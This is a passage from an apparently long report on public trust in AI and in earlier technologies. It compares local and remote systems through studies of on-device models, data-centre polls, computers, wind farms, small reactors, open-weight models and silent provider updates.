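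Learning that the models ran on the phone reassured some people but not others. Of the 11 who gave a clear view, five said local processing would change their attitude and six said it would not. One participant who had been angry found it "a little less malicious". Another said he would assume the worst whatever the companies told him, because they make money from data. As with the app that Kobsa and Knijnenburg tested, how people felt about where the computing happened depended heavily on what they thought of the company.

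Participants found TikTok's model creepier than Instagram's, but more of them preferred it. They could easily guess why a company that sells advertising would want to know their age and gender. Instagram's list of 500 scores included many labels that did not fit the picture, and 19 participants found the list random. They could see from the scores that a model was at work and what it produced, but not why. A company that published such a list could claim to be open without making its system much easier to understand.

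During the interviews, six people said they expected to change their behaviour. The researchers wrote to everyone two weeks after the last interview, and eight of the 17 who replied said they had changed it, including four who had not expected to. Some used Instagram less or posted less identifying information. One woman, a keen user of both apps, had denied TikTok access to her camera and microphone and told her adult children to be careful.

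Her remedy was more certain to work than a Facebook user's carefully chosen "likes", because a model that reads the camera has nothing to analyse without pictures. She also did not need TikTok's cooperation, because the phone's own software controls which apps may use the camera. But the remedy was crude, because it blocked her from using the camera in TikTok as well as stopping the model.

These findings come from a small and unusual group. The researchers recruited through a university's mailing list, and 12 of the 21 participants had a postgraduate degree. An hour-long conversation about surveillance might make anyone more cautious for a while, whatever the demonstration showed. The researchers also told participants that they did not know where the results went or what the companies used them for, which may have alarmed participants more than the truth would have.

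### When an institution shows its work

Facebook and TikTok users learned about a hidden system from outsiders, but an organisation that reveals its own work may get a warmer response. *Surfacing the Submerged State* (Buell, Porter and Norton, 2021) calls this operational transparency and studies it in a city government. In an earlier draft, Buell, Porter and Norton (2017) explain why they expected it to matter. In one American survey, 60% of people who had claimed a mortgage interest tax deduction denied ever using a government social programme. Like the Facebook users who thought they were seeing everything, they were using a system without noticing it.

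The draft describes an experiment with 554 people. Some watched a five-minute animation in which a government builds roads, inspects restaurants and cleans up pollution in an imaginary town, and the rest watched a clip from a computer game. Those who watched the animation trusted the government more and were more willing to pay higher taxes. But the narrator credited the government with almost everything good that happened in the town, so the animation may have persuaded people as much as it informed them.

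The published paper has stronger evidence from Boston, where residents use a phone app to report potholes, graffiti and other problems. Some users received photographs of city workers dealing with their reports. Over the next 13 months, they submitted 60% more requests than users who received no photographs, and their requests covered 38% more categories. The increase lasted 11 months and was largest among people who had already found the city at least moderately responsive. Some of the difference could reflect satisfaction with the repairs themselves, because users who received a photograph of a repair had normally also had their problem fixed.

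In a second study, residents who used a website that showed people's requests and the city's efforts to meet them became 14% more trusting of the government and 12% more supportive of it. Residents who also saw the growing backlog of unmet requests trusted the government neither more nor less than people who had seen nothing.

The city therefore seems to have lost nothing by admitting its failures, compared with staying silent. But the earlier draft says that 125 people took part in what appears to be the same experiment, which had three versions of the website. With about 42 people in each group, the experiment had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.6 standard deviations, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one. Showing people the backlog could have lowered their trust by a moderate amount without the researchers detecting it.

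The comparison also gives organisations an awkward incentive to show their work but hide their backlog, since the city gained trust only when it left the backlog out. Similarly, the draft cites earlier research in which customers of travel and dating websites valued the service more when the site displayed its effort to search for them. An AI company could win the same credit with an animation of its system "consulting" dozens of documents, although the animation would not help anyone check the answer.

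The photographs encouraged people to report problems such as potholes, which is more useful than raising trust because reporting is a form of correction. In a third study, Buell and colleagues found that transparency encouraged people to take part because they thought that the government was making more effort and that contacting it made a difference. By contrast, the tenants in Merry's study often ignored crimes, partly because they doubted that the police would help.

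A chatbot provider could try the same approach. When someone reports that a chatbot gave the wrong dose for a medicine, the provider could later send them a message explaining what it changed and showing the chatbot's new answer to the same question. If people respond as they did in Boston, they will report more errors. But a repaired model is much harder to show than a repaired pothole, which can be photographed, and a model that now answers one question correctly may still get a similar one wrong.

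### Polls on data centres

Data centres are the part of a remote AI system that the public can most easily see. Polls suggest that most Americans don't want one nearby, but the figures differ widely. *Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reported that 71% of people in a Gallup survey opposed building one in their area, including 48% who were strongly opposed. In the same survey, 53% opposed a local nuclear power plant. Opposition to nuclear plants has never exceeded 63% since Gallup first asked in 2001.

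A survey that ended in the same month found much less opposition. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) puts opposition at 49% in February and March, rising to 61% in June and July. Most of the gap between the two organisations in the spring seems to come from the answers they offered. Gallup asked whether people strongly or somewhat favoured or opposed a data centre, while Annenberg also let people say that they neither supported nor opposed it.

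| | Gallup, March | Annenberg, February–March | Annenberg, June–July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oppose | 71% | 49% | 61% |
| Favour or support | 27% | 21% | 14% |
| Neither | not offered | about 30% | 25% |
| Opposed, among those who took a side | 72% | 70% | 81% |

(The 30% is what remains after subtracting the other answers, so it may include people who did not reply.)

The two spring polls found nearly the same results among people who took a side. Many Americans apparently had no firm view in March and chose the neutral answer when it was offered. The headline figures of 71% and 49% can therefore reflect much the same public opinion.

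Timing explains the rest. Annenberg's figure rose by 12 points in about four months, more than chance would produce. Protests against data centres had spread to dozens of states by the summer, so people who had never thought about them in March may have formed an opinion by July. Opinion moved almost entirely against data centres, and support fell by a third.

Gallup also told respondents that the data centre would support AI. Among those who took a side, opposition was only two points higher in Gallup's poll than in Annenberg's, which suggests that mentioning AI did not provoke much extra hostility. But Annenberg's survey asked many questions about AI, so its respondents had probably linked data centres to AI anyway.

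Both polls asked about a data centre that might be built, and many respondents had presumably never lived near one. The results show what people expect, which may differ from how they feel after living beside one for five years. To measure the difference, a researcher would have to survey towns before and after a data centre opened, and compare them with similar towns that did not get one.

### Do people object to the AI or to the building?

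When Gallup asked people in April why they supported or opposed data centres, both sides mostly discussed them as they might discuss a new factory. Half of opponents mentioned the resources that data centres use, including 18% who mentioned water and 18% who mentioned energy. Another 16% mentioned pollution, including noise. About one in five worried about local life, such as traffic or the loss of land for other purposes, and a similar share worried about costs, such as higher electricity bills. Most of the remaining opposition came from concerns about AI. Among supporters, 55% mentioned jobs.

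Annenberg's results also suggest that opinions about data centres and opinions about AI are largely separate. Opposition to local data centres rose by 12 points, but the share of people who expected AI to harm the country went from 42% to 39%, a change small enough to be due to chance. The share who thought the government had done too little to regulate AI stayed at about 68%. If the buildings were turning people against AI, both shares should have risen, although four months may be too short for the effect to appear.

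A comparison by how much people use AI is more telling.

| Use of AI in the past month | Expect AI to harm the country | Oppose a local data centre |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 54% | 64% |
| Light | 40% | 60% |
| Heavy | 29% | 60% |

Heavy AI users and people who never used AI differed by only four points in their opposition to data centres, even though their views of AI differed by 25 points. This suggests that dislike of AI isn't the main reason people oppose data centres. A person can apparently find a chatbot useful every day and still not want a data centre nearby.

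Land, water and power may not fully explain people's opposition to data centres. Gallup found that 52% of people who were not worried about the environment opposed a local data centre, compared with 78% of those who were worried. Fewer people opposed nuclear plants, even though these also occupy land and use water, and many people fear accidents. This may be because a power plant supplies electricity while a data centre competes for it, or because people distrust AI or the companies behind it but did not think to mention this.

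A survey could test whether a building's purpose affects how much people oppose it. All respondents would read about a building with the same size, jobs, and use of water and power, but half would read that it was for AI and half that it stored records for hospitals and banks. Any difference in opposition between the two groups would come from the building's stated purpose.

Some people may be opposing data centres to express a worry they already had about AI, which would also fit with opinions about AI staying steady. About two-thirds of Americans already thought in the spring that the government should do more to regulate AI, but they had few ways to act on that view. A proposed data centre gives them a public meeting to attend and an official to write to. However, heavy users and non-users of AI oppose data centres at similar levels, which suggests that existing worries about AI explain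 only a small part of the opposition. For now, the evidence is that data centres mainly change people's attitudes to land, water and power.

### What local opposition can stop

A data centre needs land, permits and electricity, all of which officials can refuse or delay. Annenberg reports that New York and Texas have paused permits for large data centres. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, voted unanimously against annexing land for Project Blue, a large data centre, after residents objected to its likely use of water and power. The developer then pursued the project outside the city limits, with a cooling system designed to use less water.

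The people of Tucson influenced how the developer planned to cool the building, but not what any AI system inside it would do. Refusing a data centre does not change the answers a chatbot gives to people nearby, because the service already runs from other places. A planning board can therefore do little for someone who wants a chatbot to stop inventing references. If enough towns and states refuse data centres, they can slow the growth of the whole industry, which may be what some opponents want.

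Local votes also let the people who live near a data centre decide, and they may not be the people its systems affect. A county of 20,000 people can block a data centre that would serve millions. If the county approves it, a patient in another state who gets bad medical advice from a model running there has no say. Local votes are a reasonable way to deal with noise and water use, which mostly affect the neighbours, but they are poorly suited to a model's mistakes, which can affect anyone with a phone.

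Models on people's own devices do not give the public even this chance to object. TikTok's model reached users' phones as part of an app, so there was no building to oppose and no public meeting about it. The woman who turned off the app's access to her camera could do so without winning a vote, but she did it only after researchers had shown her that the model was there.

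## Did earlier technologies win more trust when they became smaller or local?

Computers filled rooms in the 1960s and sat on desks by the 1990s, long before language models began a similar move from data centres to phones. Some electricity generation has also moved from large power stations to rooftop panels and village wind turbines. In both cases, prices, ownership and people's experience with the technology changed at the same time as size.

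### The case for human-scale tools

In *Small is Beautiful*, the economist E. F. Schumacher (1973) argued that aid to poor countries failed to reach most people, who lived outside the modern sector of factories and offices. Aid went mostly to that sector because it is easier to help people who can already help themselves. He compared technologies by the cost of equipping one worker, using £1 as shorthand for traditional tools and £1,000 for a place in a Western-style factory. Poor countries could afford few £1,000 workplaces, and the factories they did build put traditional producers out of work faster than they hired them.

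Schumacher proposed an intermediate "£100 technology". A government with £1 million could equip 10,000 workers with it, compared with 1,000 in modern factories. The equipment would be more productive than traditional tools but simple enough for its users to understand and repair on the spot. Users' ability to do this matters most for oversight, and depends on the equipment's simplicity rather than its size.

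In another chapter, which the Schumacher Center for a New Economics traces to a 1971 lecture, he added that technology, unlike nature, does not stop growing at a suitable size, so people have to set the limit. But he did not think small was always best, and wrote that he would have had to argue the other way if people had worshipped smallness.

In *Tools for Conviviality* (1973), the social critic Ivan Illich counted schools, hospitals and road systems as tools, and argued that they pass through two stages, or "watersheds". In medicine, he put the first around 1913, when a patient began to have a better than even chance of effective treatment from a doctor, according to a later commentary also called *Tools for Conviviality* (2022). He put the second in the 1950s, when he thought medicine had begun to cause new kinds of harm. Illich wrote that an enterprise that grows past this point "frustrates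 the end for which it was originally designed" (quoted in C4SS's *The Thought of Ivan Illich*).

A tool can become what Illich called a radical monopoly. Ill Will's *Illich as Revolutionary* links this to the point where a tool starts to paralyse people's ability to act for themselves. Cars are the usual example. Once a city has spread out to suit drivers, even people who don't own a car can no longer walk to work.

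Illich wanted "convivial" tools, which anyone can use, as often or as seldom as they like, for purposes they choose. One of his examples was the telephone, because anybody with a coin could call anybody and no official could decide what they said. The handset was small, but it was useless without a national network that, in the United States, belonged mostly to one company. Illich's test is about who decides how to use a tool, so a large remote system can pass it.

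The political theorist Langdon Winner doubted that smaller tools would change who held power. In *Mythinformation* (IEEE Spectrum, 1984), he examined the hope that cheap computers would be a "great equalizer". People who held this hope assumed that ordinary people lacked power because they lacked information, which a home computer would supply. Winner replied that power also takes money, organisation and the ability to act on what one knows. He compared a computer owner who felt a match for the National Security Agency to a hang-glider pilot who felt a match for the US Air Force. Large organisations were buying computers too, and could do more with them.

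Winner (1986) made a similar complaint in *The Whale and the Reactor* about the "appropriate technology" movement, which drew on Schumacher's ideas. Its members built solar heaters and small wind machines, hoping that better tools would spread and change society. Winner thought they had neglected politics. He dated the movement's end to the evening Ronald Reagan was elected in November 1980, a claim that *The New Atlantis* calls ludicrous. Falling oil prices later in the decade would have hurt the movement under any president.

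Neither Schumacher nor Illich measured whether people trusted small tools more or caught more of their faults. The longest record on both questions comes from computing.

### What people thought of computers before they owned one

The sociologist Robert Lee studied public attitudes toward computers for IBM, then the largest computer maker. He first held exploratory interviews to find the range of opinions. In May 1963, interviewers questioned 3,000 people chosen to represent the American public. Few of them had ever seen a computer.

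Participants rated how far they agreed with a series of statements. Lee then used factor analysis to find groups of statements that the same people tended to agree with. In 1970 he reported two such groups. Statements in the first described the computer as a useful tool that would help business, science and the space programme. Those in the second described it as a thinking machine that acted on its own and made people seem less important.

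Scores on the two beliefs were independent, so someone could be both excited about computers and uneasy about them, much as people can both trust and distrust an AI system. Lee had reported earlier, in the trade magazine Datamation in December 1966, that the useful-tool view dominated. The unease came mainly from the idea of a machine that could outthink people, and much less from fear of losing jobs.

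Lee also described misconceptions that might make people worse at correcting a computer. People knew computers were accurate at arithmetic and wrongly concluded that computers always gave the right answer to larger problems. They saw the machine but overlooked the programmers, so they did not realise that bad instructions or data would produce bad answers. Lee thought this encouraged an unhealthy awe of the machine.

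He also found that among better-educated people, unease was highest in those most remote from computers, lower in those who knew something about data processing, and almost absent in those who used the machines directly. This seems to suggest that people trust nearby machines more, but the computers were large for everyone, and the groups differed in how much contact they had with them.

Lee cited the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who had studied about 60 users of Project MAC at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. They shared one large, remote computer through terminals, and Neisser found a marked absence of anxiety about it. Regular use seems to have been enough to make it ordinary to them, though people who worked with computers at MIT may never have been anxious.

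Manufacturers were already marketing small computers as likeable. In the same issue of Datamation, Digital Equipment Corporation advertised three models as "friendly, approachable, creatively adaptable", with prices from $10,000. An advertisement for a rival machine, which cost $15,000 and weighed 250 pounds (113 kg), pictured an engineer's 12-year-old son writing a program for it.

### What changed as computers reached the desk

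Part of the fall in unease about computers seems to have come before desktop computers spread, too early for smaller machines to explain it. Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) found that 37% of adults thought computers dehumanised society, compared with 54% in a 1971 survey sponsored by Time magazine and a federation of computing societies. The newer answers date from 1975, when the first popular home computers were kits for hobbyists, two years before the Apple II went on sale.

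The comparison is rough because 36% of the 843 respondents in the 1975 survey were students or aged 20 and under, which left a smaller group of adults. Those adults may also have differed from those in the 1971 survey in ways that nobody recorded. Even so, Creative Computing reports that people had grown more optimistic about computers in general, but not about data banks holding credit records. The share who thought nobody could escape the influence of computers barely changed, at 92%.

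These exceptions fit Winner's criticism. A computer on the kitchen table lets its owner write letters and play games, but not correct an error in a lender's files. People also kept worrying about such files. In January 1980, The Christian Science Monitor's *US weighs computers* reported a Louis Harris poll in which 60% of Americans thought computers had improved life in the country. But slightly more than half saw a threat to privacy, and 80% thought computers made it easier to obtain confidential information improperly.

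An Australian survey suggests that trust in computers did not grow steadily. *Attitudes toward Technology as Predictors of Online Catalog Usage* (Noble and O'Connor, 1986) describes how Morrison repeated Lee's study with Australian students and published the results in 1983. This time, the strongest group of answers combined fears about jobs, dehumanisation, unreliable machines and their power over people's lives. Desktop computers were on sale by then, so their arrival had not removed these fears. The students differed from Lee's participants in age and country, and 20 years had passed, so the change in answers could have many causes.

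In 1984, Noble and O'Connor surveyed 271 users of a new computerised catalogue at a university library in New South Wales. They found that 95.6% considered the catalogue acceptable, but the users' distrust of computers in general varied widely. The questions appeared on the catalogue's own terminals, which excluded people who avoided the catalogue, so true acceptance was probably lower.

People who distrusted computers said they were less likely than others to use the catalogue in future, though both groups' average answers were close to the most favourable one. A general distrust of computers apparently did little to stop people using a system that found them a book. They could check its answer by walking to the shelf, but most people have no such easy way to check a chatbot's advice on tax.

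In the mid-1990s, the Times Mirror Center found that one in three American adults regularly used a home computer and considered it indispensable. Lower prices were drawing in new kinds of buyers. *Attitudes Toward Computers* (Brock and Sulsky, 1994) still found Lee's two separate beliefs, one about the computer as a useful tool and another about it as an independent machine. Both were related to how much people used computers.

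Size alone does not explain what did improve. A machine that costs a tenth as much reaches people who could never have used the old one, and they gain experience with it. It also runs different programs, used for writing letters whose mistakes anyone can spot rather than for payrolls that only specialists saw. To isolate size, someone in the 1980s would have had to give one group desktop computers and another group terminals connected to a mainframe, with the same screen, programs and price. If both groups had come to trust their machines equally, the computer's size would not have mattered.

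Lee warned against assuming that familiarity would always remove unease. He was unsure how non-technical people would react to programs that could adapt and hold a conversation. Few people could use such programs until decades later.

### Who owns the wind farm

Wind power offers a better chance to separate the size of a machine from its ownership, because communities and companies can both own large or small wind farms. Charles Warren and Malcolm McFadyen (2010), in *Does community ownership affect public attitudes to wind energy?*, compared the island of Gigha with the neighbouring Kintyre peninsula in south-west Scotland. Gigha's residents had bought the island in 2002 and then put up three second-hand turbines, which they called the Dancing Ladies. Companies owned the wind farms on Kintyre.

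People on Gigha, where the turbines were community-owned, were consistently more positive about wind power than people on Kintyre. Warren and McFadyen concluded that more community ownership could improve attitudes to wind farms in Scotland. The comparison is suggestive, but it does not isolate ownership, because the wind farms also differed in size. Gigha had three turbines with a combined capacity of less than 1 megawatt, while the Beinn an Tuirc wind farm on Kintyre had 46 turbines and a capacity of about 30 megawatts. Gigha's residents had also just taken charge of their whole island, and their pride in that may have made them view the turbines more favourably.

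Musall and Kuik (2011) found a similar pattern in eastern Germany, where residents were more positive about local turbines in a town whose community co-owned them than in one where a company owned them. This makes it less likely that Gigha was a special case, though the two German towns may also have differed in ways other than ownership.

People also choose whether to become owners. Bauwens and Devine-Wright (2018) surveyed members and non-members of Belgian energy cooperatives and found that members had more positive attitudes to renewable energy. Joining might have improved their attitudes, but people who already liked renewable energy had more reason to join. Someone who runs a language model at home may likewise have trusted such models before downloading one.

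Community ownership doesn't require a small wind farm. Middelgrunden, which opened in 2001 in the sea just outside Copenhagen's harbour, has 20 turbines and a capacity of 40 megawatts, more than Beinn an Tuirc. A cooperative with more than 8,000 members owned half of it. A survey of people who live near large and small wind farms, with both cooperative and company ownership at each size, could estimate the effects of size and ownership separately.

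Ownership, too, can mean an income for residents, a vote on what happens to the turbines, or simply the knowledge that no outsider is profiting from their hill. Only the vote lets residents correct problems directly, for example by having a noisy turbine stopped at night. The income might even discourage them from doing so, since a village that lives partly on its turbines has a reason to play down complaints.

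### Would people prefer a small reactor?

The nuclear industry hopes small reactors will be easier to build and for the public to accept. The International Atomic Energy Agency defines small modular reactors as reactors producing up to about 300 megawatts of electricity, roughly a third of a typical large reactor's output. Their makers plan to build them largely in factories, and many designs rely on natural circulation to cool the reactor if the power fails.

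Most polls ask about nuclear power in general, as Gallup did when it compared a local nuclear plant with a data centre. Even a poll that found more support for "small modular reactors" would be hard to interpret, because the name also suggests that the reactors are new and possibly safer. A fair test would describe two plants with the same safety record, cost per unit of electricity and total output, one with a single large reactor and the other with several small ones.

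Making a reactor smaller doesn't remove some worries about nuclear power, such as waste. Krall, Macfarlane and Ewing (2022) studied three small designs and estimated that, for the same energy, they would produce two to 30 times the volume of nuclear waste that a large reactor does. The designs' makers have disputed such figures. Residents who learned of the dispute might come to trust a small plant less.

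Experience of living near a nuclear plant may affect public support more than the plant's size does. Surveys by Bisconti Research, which the nuclear industry paid for, have repeatedly found more support for nuclear power among people who live near large existing plants than in the country as a whole. These neighbours know the plant, but it also often pays much of the local property tax, and people who strongly dislike nuclear power may have moved away or never moved in.

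Local bodies had real influence over a planned small nuclear plant in Idaho, though cost mattered most. A group of mostly town-owned utilities in the western United States agreed to buy electricity from six small reactors designed by NuScale. In January 2023, the expected price rose from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour. The utilities' contracts let them withdraw at set stages, and too few were willing to commit. The group and NuScale cancelled the project that November. The towns' power to stop the project came from their contracts, and similar contracts for a large reactor would have given them the same right.

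### Why small technologies spread faster

People have good reasons to adopt small technologies faster, even where it is unclear whether they trust them more. In *Diffusion of Innovations*, first published in 1962, Everett Rogers named five features that speed up adoption: a clear advantage over what people already use, a good fit with their habits and values, simplicity, the chance to try it on a limited scale, and results that others can see.

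Hybrid corn was his classic example. Ryan and Gross (1943) interviewed 259 farmers in two Iowa communities, and all but two had adopted the new seed by 1941. A typical farmer planted a small plot first, then took three or four years to start using hybrid seed on all his land. He could compare the two crops in his own fields, and his neighbours could compare them from the road.

The corn trial tested the seed as well as introducing farmers to it, because bad seed would have produced a bad harvest. A chatbot is much easier to try, but users may learn much less from trying it, because they often never find out which answers were wrong.

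In *Granular technologies to accelerate decarbonization* (2020), Charlie Wilson and colleagues compared energy technologies by the size and cost of a single unit. They called technologies with small, cheap units "granular", such as solar panels and electric bicycles, and those with large, expensive units "lumpy", such as nuclear power stations. Granular technologies tended to spread faster, carry less investment risk and fall in price more quickly.

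This is partly because manufacturers learn from repetition. Suppose three technologies each reach a total capacity of 1,000 megawatts, and the cost of a unit falls by 10% every time the number built doubles. The last unit then costs 0.9ⁿ times as much as the first, where n is the number of doublings.

| Size of one unit | Units built | Doublings | Cost of last unit compared with first |
|---|---|---|---|
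| 100 megawatts | 10 | 3.3 | 70% |
| 1 megawatt | 1,000 | 10.0 | 35% |
| 10 kilowatts | 100,000 | 16.6 | 17% |

In this example, a 1-megawatt unit could start out costing twice as much per megawatt as a 100-megawatt unit and eventually cost the same. A small unit also takes less time to build, so a faulty design can be replaced sooner, and one failure wastes less money. But manufacturers and investors make these corrections, and a homeowner with a faulty solar panel may not notice for months that it is producing too little.

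Fast adoption also doesn't show that people use a technology carefully. Rogers described how snowmobiles spread among the Skolt Sami, reindeer herders in northern Finland, in the 1960s. A snowmobile is small, and each household could own one, try it and see the neighbours using theirs. Within about a decade, nearly every household had one. But the machines frightened the reindeer, fewer calves were born, and the average household's herd fell from 52 animals to 12. Most families gave up herding, and they now needed cash for fuel and repairs. They had adopted the snowmobile quickly because it saved days of travel, and by the time the harm to the herds was clear, it was hard to go back.

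### The World Bank's "small AI"

The World Bank's *Digital Progress and Trends Report 2025* makes a case for small technology that echoes Schumacher's. It recommends that poorer countries use "small AI", meaning affordable applications for particular local needs that can run on everyday devices such as phones. A farmer might photograph a diseased leaf to find out what is wrong with it, or a nurse might get help with a diagnosis in the local language. The Bank argues that many countries lack the electricity, computing power, data and skills to build the largest AI systems, but can benefit from AI without building them.

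Small AI therefore includes more than small models and local systems. An application can be cheap, speak Hausa and work on an old phone while sending each question to a model in another country. It would meet a local need without giving its users control of the hardware. Its low price would fit Schumacher's criteria, but he also wanted villagers to be able to repair their equipment, and few farmers could repair a program that misjudges leaves.

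The Bank's argument is based mainly on cost and access, and its evidence on use comes largely from big remote systems. Its economists Liu and Wang (2024) studied visits to 40 generative AI tools, including ChatGPT, and found that middle-income countries produced about half of the traffic and low-income countries less than 1%. Cost and poor connections could explain the low-income figure without any difference in trust. Web traffic also doesn't measure whether visitors believed what they read.

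A World Bank trial in Nigeria gives better evidence of benefit, but it also used a large remote model. De Simone and colleagues (2025) randomly offered secondary-school students in Benin City a place in a six-week after-school programme using Microsoft's Copilot under a teacher's guidance. Those with a place scored about 0.3 standard deviations higher on a final test of English, digital skills and knowledge of AI. The others received no extra lessons, so the additional teaching may explain part of the gain.

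The test measured what students learned, not how often they accepted a wrong answer. A trial of small AI could measure how often farmers do. All of them would use the same leaf-diagnosis program, but it would run on the phone for half of them and in a distant data centre for the other half. Agronomists would inspect the same plants and count how often each group treated a crop for a disease it did not have.

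## Is a local AI system easier to correct than a remote one?

The owner of a local system can change it without asking anyone, but usually has to find and repair faults alone. Users of a remote system have to wait for the provider to repair it, but one repair then fixes it for everyone.

The clinic whose AI system sometimes left allergies out of referral letters could run a model on its own server or use one hosted by a provider.

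| | Model on the clinic's server | Provider's remote model |
|---|---|---|
| Who might notice the fault | The clinic's staff and the doctors who receive its letters | The same people at every clinic that uses the model, and the provider |
| Who can retrain or replace the model | The clinic, if someone there knows how | The provider, though the clinic can move to a competitor |
| Who can change the instructions or add a check | The clinic | The clinic and the provider |
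| How a repair reaches other clinics | Each has to hear about it and install it | The provider applies it to all of them |
| Who can stop the system | The clinic, but only its own copy | The clinic for itself, the provider for everyone |

The third row matters most in practice. The clinic could tell the model to list every allergy, or compare each letter with the patient's record before sending it. Either remedy would work wherever the model runs. Retraining a model is much harder, and few clinics could do it even if they had the model file.

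For *Can AI interview?* (2026), Guven, Gårdhus and colleagues at the University of Copenhagen had a small open-weight model on their own server interview students by text. On the first day, it repeated questions, and in one interview it wrote long off-topic passages. The researchers discarded that day's four AI-led interviews, revised the system and continued the experiment. The fault was hard to miss with only four interviews to read. If they changed only the software and instructions around the model, they could have made the same repair with a remote one.

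### Why enthusiasts run their own models

The fullest account of why people choose local systems comes from a study of r/LocalLLaMA, a Reddit forum about running open-weight models at home or at work. For *Open AI in the Wild*, Lee, Howison and colleagues (2026) collected 52,518 posts and 731,615 comments from March 2023 to January 2025. They used software to sort the posts by topic, then read a sample closely.

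The paper describes that sample both as 134 posts with 2,270 comments and as 124 posts with 14,813 comments. The figure of 134 posts matches the paper's breakdown by subject (55 + 79), while the figure of 14,813 comments matches its average of 119.46 per post. The 2,270 comments may be the ones the researchers analysed in detail, but the paper doesn't explain the difference. The discrepancy matters less than it would in a poll, because the study describes the reasons people gave rather than how many people gave each one.

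Control and stability were among the main reasons. One member complained that unannounced updates to a remote model had broken their workflow. Another had received very different answers to the same prompt, though this can also happen when a model hasn't changed, because most chatbots generate text partly at random. Members also wanted privacy, in one case to protect therapy patients.

Members cited cost both for and against local systems. One had processed 8 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for $20 of electricity and put the cheapest remote price at $400. Another calculated that an Apple computer would have to run at full capacity for six years before it became cheaper than using OpenAI's models. The two calculations are compatible because the first leaves out the price of the computer.

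The main deterrents were effort and weaker performance. Members described confusing installation steps and a steep learning curve, and said open models generally lagged behind the best remote ones, especially in languages other than English. Both the models and the software have improved since January 2025, so some of these complaints may be out of date.

People who run local systems can also get help correcting them from others on the forum. When updates to the software for running models kept breaking older model files, members backed a more stable file format, and one built a separate version of the software. After someone tested how much quality a model loses when compressed to fit a home computer, others added results from their own machines.

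However, these are enthusiasts, and many of them enjoy this work. A receptionist who inherits a local system from a former colleague may not know the forum exists. People who tried a local model and gave up are also less likely to post there, so the forum probably makes local systems seem easier to maintain than they are.

### Remote models that change without notice

The forum members' complaint about unannounced changes is well founded. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) explains that in ordinary software, a developer who builds on someone else's program can choose a version, test it and decide when to adopt a new one. But a provider can change a remote language model without changing its name or web address. Guven and colleagues cite this as a reason to use a local model, because a change halfway through a study could make later interviews differ from earlier ones.

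In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined what nine providers disclose about such changes. A provider can retrain the model or alter the filters around it, its standing instructions (the system prompt), or the rules that decide which model answers which question. All nine offered names for particular versions of their models, but only five documented names that stay fixed to one version. Two published a list showing which version each general name currently referred to. DeepSeek used the name "deepseek-chat" for several successive versions of its model, starting in May 2024.

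None of the nine providers published enough for an outsider to confirm that the model answering their questions was the one described in the provider's safety report. A hospital that reads a good report may therefore be using a slightly different model. Six providers also had terms of service that restrict comparative testing or competitive uses of the model, which could discourage outsiders from checking. One person scored the providers and a co-author audited the evidence. The scores measure what providers disclose, so they don't show how often the models change.

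*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) looked for changes in 189 remote services. Every hour for more than four months, the researchers sent each service short requests and recorded the probabilities that its model gave to possible next words. A lasting shift in those probabilities suggests that something has changed. The researchers found 37 suspected changes across 29 of the services. Two providers they contacted would not give details, and one said it made changes regularly.

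Thirty-four of the 37 suspected changes affected open-weight models that companies were running for their customers. This shows that choosing an open-weight model isn't enough to prevent silent changes. Users who don't hold the copy that answers their questions have to trust whoever does. The count doesn't show that open-weight models change more often than others, because that also depends on how many of the 189 services used them.

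Outsiders are getting better at detecting these changes. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that costs about a thirtieth as much as the alternatives and doesn't need the model's probabilities. It finds prompts whose answers change noticeably when the model changes even slightly, then sends them repeatedly. The researchers tried it on 131 services. They also mention three incidents in 2025 in which Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, ran with altered instructions because of rogue employees or bad updates.

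A test of this kind can show that a model has changed, but not whether it got better or worse. Some unannounced changes fix faults, and users of a remote model get those fixes without doing anything. A local model stays the same until its owner replaces it, which protects a researcher's experiment but also preserves the model's faults.

### What it costs to control the model

Local systems also tend to have more faults to correct, because a laptop or phone can run only a small model. Alkiek, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *HARISSA*, note that small models go wrong mainly on questions that need specialist knowledge or several steps of reasoning. They gave multiple-choice tests to a model with 4 billion parameters under three conditions: answering directly, reasoning at length before every answer, and following their method, which uses the model's internal state to predict whether an answer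 is right and has the model reason at length only when needed.

| | Answers directly | Always reasons first | Reasons when needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical licensing questions, right | 78.8% | 86.2% | 85.7% |
| Average time for each of these | 9.8 seconds | 81.0 seconds | 33.0 seconds |
| Medical entrance questions, right | 63.6% | 68.6% | 68.5% |
| General reasoning, right | 82.2% | 90.6% | 88.7% |

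A doctor using the fastest setting would get wrong answers to about one in five licensing questions. Reasoning removes about a third of those errors but takes 81 seconds, and few people would wait that long between patients. These times come from a data-centre processor, so a laptop would probably take longer.

The method can also withhold an answer it predicts is wrong and pass the question to a person. This could help with correction, because people often miss errors even when they can see a system's workings. But it only works if someone who can answer the question is available, and a person alone with a laptop may have no one to ask.

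There is little evidence on how many owners test their local models. Lee and colleagues found that forum members often shared compressed models without any standard test of quality, so other users couldn't tell how the models compared with the originals. If these enthusiasts often skip standard tests, less interested owners probably do too.

Even careful owners see too few cases to find rare faults. Suppose the clinic writes 40 letters a day, one letter in 1,000 omits an allergy, and someone notices 5% of these omissions. The clinic will produce a faulty letter about every 25 working days and notice one about every 500 working days, or two years. If 1,000 clinics of the same size use one remote model, they will notice two faulty letters a day between them. The provider could find the fault within a week if the clinics report what they notice and somebody reads the reports.

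A developer that learns of a fault in its open-weight model can publish a corrected version but can't withdraw the old one. Seger and colleagues, cited by Lee and colleagues, warned in 2023 that open models have no "undo button". A website can take down the file, but the copies on people's machines will keep working. Users can also remove a model's safeguards, and the developer can't restore them.

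Some users value this permanence. Nobody can take away a downloaded model, so the people who protested when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o could have kept using it if it had been an open-weight model. Some members of r/LocalLLaMA also thought that publishing models makes them harder to regulate, and did not see that as a drawback. But anyone who wants to prevent harm from a faulty model would want to be able to withdraw it.

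### One update to GPT-4o

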